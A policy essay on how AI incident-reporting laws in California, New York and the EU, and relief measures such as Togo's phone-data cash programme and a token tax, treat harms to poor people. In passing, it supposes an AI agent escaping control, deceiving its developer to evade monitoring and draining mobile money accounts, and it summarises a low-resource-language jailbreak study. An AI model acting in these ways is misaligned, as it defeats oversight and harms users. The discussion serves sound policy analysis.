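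*California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

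The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds. New York had originally set the casualty threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

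The EU's AI Act sets no such numbers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" to include a single death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds rules on how to report these incidents. The table compares what developers have to report.

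| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured | More than 50, or one if the developer loses control of the model | Same as California | One |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | Same as California | "Serious harm", with no fixed sum |
| Breaches of fundamental rights | Not included | Not included | Included |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
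| Must say who was harmed | No | No | Yes |

A threshold set in dollars is easier to reach in rich places. If households earning $100,000 a year each lost savings worth half a year's income, 20,000 of them would together lose $1 billion. If the households earned $2,000 a year, it would take a million of them to reach the same total.

The death threshold has no such bias. Fifty-one deaths meet it whether the victims are bankers or farm labourers, and the Californian law does not require them to have lived in California. But somebody has to notice the deaths and connect them to an AI model, which is less likely in a country that registers few of its deaths.

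The dollar threshold therefore matters most when a harm ruins people without injuring them. An AI agent that escaped control and emptied 2 million mobile money accounts holding $100 each would have taken $200 million. The developer would not have to report this theft in California or New York unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived the developer to get round monitoring, but it would have to report a single theft of $1.1 billion from a bank. Both states do exclude falls in share prices, which mostly affect the rich, from the losses they count.

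Equity weights could correct the bias, but counting the people affected would be simpler. For example, an incident could also qualify if 10,000 people each lost more than a quarter of a year's income. Developers could only roughly estimate how many people would lose that much, but the same is true of dollar damage.

The EU requires developers to assess systemic risks in advance, but a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. A disaster confined to a poor country outside the EU might therefore not qualify, however many people it killed.

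### What three international reports say about unequal risk

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that many existing harms "fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged populations". Its summary identifies women and children as victims of sexual deepfakes but does not compare people by income, so it gives only general support to the claim that poor people suffer first.

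The panel says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Its mandate keeps it from prescribing policies, but it calls for sustained investment in each country's ability to test and adapt AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, and he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

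The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic. It says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. It advises poorer countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and only later try to build their own advanced models. Much of the early benefit could come from what the Bank calls "small AI", cheap tools that work through text messages or voice calls on a basic phone.

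The Bank also warns against depending on a few foreign suppliers, and wants countries to have systems that can work with several. This could reduce severe harm as well as costs. If a health ministry could switch to another supplier within a day, a fault in one company's model would do much less damage to patients who have no other clinic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, focuses on risks from the most capable systems. It estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It doesn't recommend policies, but it describes ways to make societies more resilient, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and helping institutions respond to new threats. People who can't afford a generator or a private hospital would benefit most from these measures.

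### Safety tests and incident reports

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. These tests mostly measure what the model can do, not who would suffer if someone misused it. Developers could find out through surveys and community consultations about a model's effects on people, "including vulnerable groups". The EU code lists these as possible research methods, but developers are free to use others instead.

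A security test could check whether a model can break into a copy of a village clinic's outdated computers as well as a bank's network. If the developer tested it only on the bank's network, a model that failed to break in would look safe even if it could easily get into the clinic's computers.

Safety tests in more languages would help too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into less widely used languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of them in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1 per cent in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but the UN panel still found that most languages "are either excluded or have much lower performance", according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026).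 Weak safeguards in Zulu endanger everyone, because an attacker who speaks only English can use a translation tool.

After an incident, the EU code requires developers to report "the victim or affected group" as far as they know it. California and New York ask only for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

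American mortgage records are some evidence that adding a few questions to a form can reveal who fares worse. Since 1990, lenders have had to record the race and income of people who apply for a mortgage. These records showed that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants far more often than white ones, but not why. To investigate why, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected applicants' credit histories and other details, and reported in 1992 that a gap remained after accounting for them.

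AI developers will seldom know the incomes of the people harmed. They could more easily report where those people live, what kind of organisation was attacked, how many people rely on it, and whether its users had another way to get the same service. California and New York keep individual reports confidential but will publish anonymous annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. These summaries could count victims by region and type of organisation without identifying anyone.

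### Protecting hospitals and benefit claimants

In 2024 the US government proposed spending $800 million to help about 2,000 poorly resourced hospitals meet basic security standards, or roughly $400,000 each. Congress did not fund the plan. There is little direct evidence on how many attacks such spending would prevent, but the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted English hospitals in 2017, suggests that basic maintenance can help a lot. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. A single grant would still not be enough, because a hospital needs staff to install updates every week.

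After an attack, relief money should also reach hospitals that don't ask for it. Many American hospitals with serious losses from the Change Healthcare hack got no federal advance. The government already had records of what Medicare normally paid each hospital, so it could have sent money automatically when those payments stopped and recovered any excess later.

Rights of appeal have the same weakness, since few victims of Robodebt used theirs. EU data protection law lets people contest a decision that a computer made alone and ask for human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act adds duties for systems that help governments decide who gets benefits, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed those duties.

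Collective legal challenges can help people who don't appeal themselves. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined records from different agencies to look for benefit fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation took the government to court. In 2020 the judges ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, without requiring any claimant to prove that the system had wronged her.

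The law could also require an agency to halt and recheck all similar decisions once, say, a fifth of appeals against them had succeeded. In Michigan, where nearly all appeals against fraud findings succeeded, this rule would probably have stopped the accusations long before the agency did.

### Payments that start automatically

Governments can arrange income support before a disaster and start paying as soon as some measurement crosses a threshold. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme, for example, regularly pays about 100,000 poor households in the dry north, and many more when satellite images show that drought has damaged the vegetation.

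Paying people before a disaster seems to help. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 Bangladeshi households that were about to be flooded. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

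Choosing a measurement for an AI shock would be harder. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed automatic payments in the United States when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Suppose AI put 200,000 call-centre workers out of work in a country with a labour force of 50 million. Unemployment would rise by only 0.4 points, too little to trigger payments. It might rise by even less in a poor country, where someone who loses an office job may have to sell food on the street and would still count as employed. A trigger based on wages or jobs in each town would catch more of these losses.

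Many poor countries would also struggle to pay for relief programmes. An October 2026 UN report recommends retraining and social assistance for workers affected by rapid economic change, but nearly half of the world's poorest countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026).

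### How Togo used phone records to find poor people

When COVID-19 reached Togo in March 2020, the government had no register of poor households. Within about a month it had launched a cash programme called Novissi. People signed up by dialling a code on a basic mobile phone and entering their voter card number, and the government sent the money to their phones. At first it paid informal workers around Lomé, the capital, using the occupations listed on the voter register to identify them.

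That method worked badly in the countryside, where most people farm and an occupation says little about who is poorest. For a rural expansion later that year, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers:

1. They used estimates of wealth based on satellite images and other data to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, which are small administrative areas.
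2. They surveyed about 9,000 phone subscribers about their living conditions and estimated how much each household consumed.
3. They trained a machine-learning model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with low consumption. It used records of when and how people made calls, sent texts and used mobile money, but not what they said.
4. The model estimated the consumption of everyone who signed up in the chosen cantons. The programme paid those below about $1.25 a day.

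Women received about $15 a month and men about $13, for five months.

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared this method with alternatives. The rural programme could afford to pay about 29 per cent of the people they studied, so they checked what share of the poorest 29 per cent each method would miss. The phone model missed roughly half, while choosing at random would have missed 71 per cent.

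The phone method left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It left out 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that rely on a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register and would have had to build one during a pandemic.

These figures leave out people who never entered the system. About 85 per cent of households had a phone, but only about 65 per cent of individuals did. Others had no voter card, had not heard of Novissi, or could not complete the registration. They are much like the people Lechuga López and Lara call economically invisible. Better software would not have found them, though local officials with paper forms might have.

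*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by the same research group, reports a randomised trial in which the money improved recipients' food security and mental health. But the researchers could not detect these improvements from phone records alone.

This is a serious limitation in an AI shock because it suggests that phone records are better for identifying people who have been poor for years than people who have just become poor. A clerk who lost her job last week might still use her phone like someone with a salary. Novissi also wouldn't work if the shock disabled the phone or payment network, so a government that relied on it would need a stock of cash or vouchers too.

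### A tax on AI use

*Position* proposes a token tax, which could help fund such programmes. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government $0.10.

Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing tokens in the country where the customer is, not where the company or its computers are. A country with no AI companies could then collect money from the tax, and a company could not escape it by moving its data centres abroad.

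Because companies might under-report tokens, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the count against its own records. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard charge based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, inspectors would examine the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work reliably yet, so for now the tax would depend on inspections, which companies would probably resist to protect their trade secrets.

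Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax might discourage innovation, so they would exempt small firms and could delay it until AI profits were very large. Companies could also pass the cost on to customers and price out those who can barely afford AI now, a problem the proposal leaves to further research. A firm could avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers, though governments might be able to detect this if they kept a register of advanced chips. Setting up the tax and the register would be expensive, but Irwin and colleagues expect the cost to be small compared with the taxes governments would lose if AI replaced many workers.

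Powerful countries might also block the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone, but the poorest countries would have little to bargain with unless the EU or another large market joined them.

A tax on computation would be easier to check than a token tax, but Irwin and colleagues argue that its revenue would fall as models became more efficient. If a model needed half as much computation to write the same text, the computation tax would halve, while a token tax would stay the same. However, their token tax is a percentage of the price, which weakens this argument. If competition forced a company to halve its price, the token tax would also halve.

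Another difficulty is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else. An insurer that replaced its payroll clerks with AI would therefore pay nothing on those tokens. This exemption avoids discouraging investment, but the tax would then do little to slow the replacement of workers.

The revenue might be modest where people need it most. If consumers in a country of 50 million people spent $200 million a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $20 million, or 40 cents per person. That could still give about 286,000 people five monthly payments of $14, roughly what Novissi paid its rural recipients.

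### Would preventing catastrophe help poor people more?

A safeguard that stops an AI model from helping to make a virus protects even a Togolese farmer who has no phone or voter card and has never heard of AI, whereas no relief programme reaches everyone. Murray and colleagues projected that a pandemic like that of 1918 would kill 62 million people, nearly all in developing countries. If so, safeguards that lowered its chance by one percentage point would save about 600,000 lives in those countries on average. Prevention at the source is probably better than relief at protecting poor people from harms that kill quickly and on a large scale, and it is the only way to protect them from extinction.

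The argument is much weaker for harms that happen when AI does what its owner wants, such as layoffs and unfair debts. Prevention can also fail, and relief can work even if nobody foresaw the cause. A government that can send cash within a week could use the same system after a flood, a cyberattack or a wave of layoffs.

The two would compete less for government money than it might seem. Britain gave the team that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million, while it spends more than £300 billion a year on pensions and benefits. They compete more for charitable foundations' money and regulators' staff. An agency with 20 AI specialists has fewer available to audit benefit systems if some are testing models for dangerous biological knowledge.

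Some measures cost almost nothing, such as adding a question about victims to an incident form. Others put reducing misuse in direct conflict with protecting the people who are hit first. For example, the EU code suggests limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce misuse, but this could leave a small clinic without the security tools that a large hospital has.

### Who takes part in making the rules?

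The UN panel has broader membership than most bodies that advise on AI. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, close to Africa's share of the world's population, and one of its two chairs is the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Poor countries therefore have a voice on the panel, but poor people may not, because the members are experts. The panel presented its findings at a UN meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform another such meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Canadian research institute Mila.

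Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in a United Nations statement that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". Consultation might prevent some of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by income and other characteristics, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the results, which was less biased than a comparison model and no less capable. But the participants all lived in the United States, and they set rules for a chatbot's behaviour rather than limits on the risk a company could impose on other people.

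Public participation can change how governments spend money. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (Gonçalves, 2014) found that cities which let residents help set the budget spent a larger share on sanitation and health, and that fewer infants died. Residents knew which streets had no sewers. They would know less about testing an AI model, but they could tell a regulator which services they depend on and how long they could manage without them.

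The California and New York laws give victims a limited role. Members of the public can report incidents, but only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for penalties if it breaks the safety and reporting rules. California also lets a developer's safety staff sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Neither law creates a similar right to sue for people harmed by a model. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law. California's yearly review of definitions covers which models and companies the law applies to, but not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The reviewers must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, but the law does not mention people who might be harmed.

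The Californian law reserves places for workers' representatives and consumer advocates on a group that will plan a public computing centre. Members are unpaid, so a cleaner paid by the hour could lose a day's wages each time she attended a meeting.
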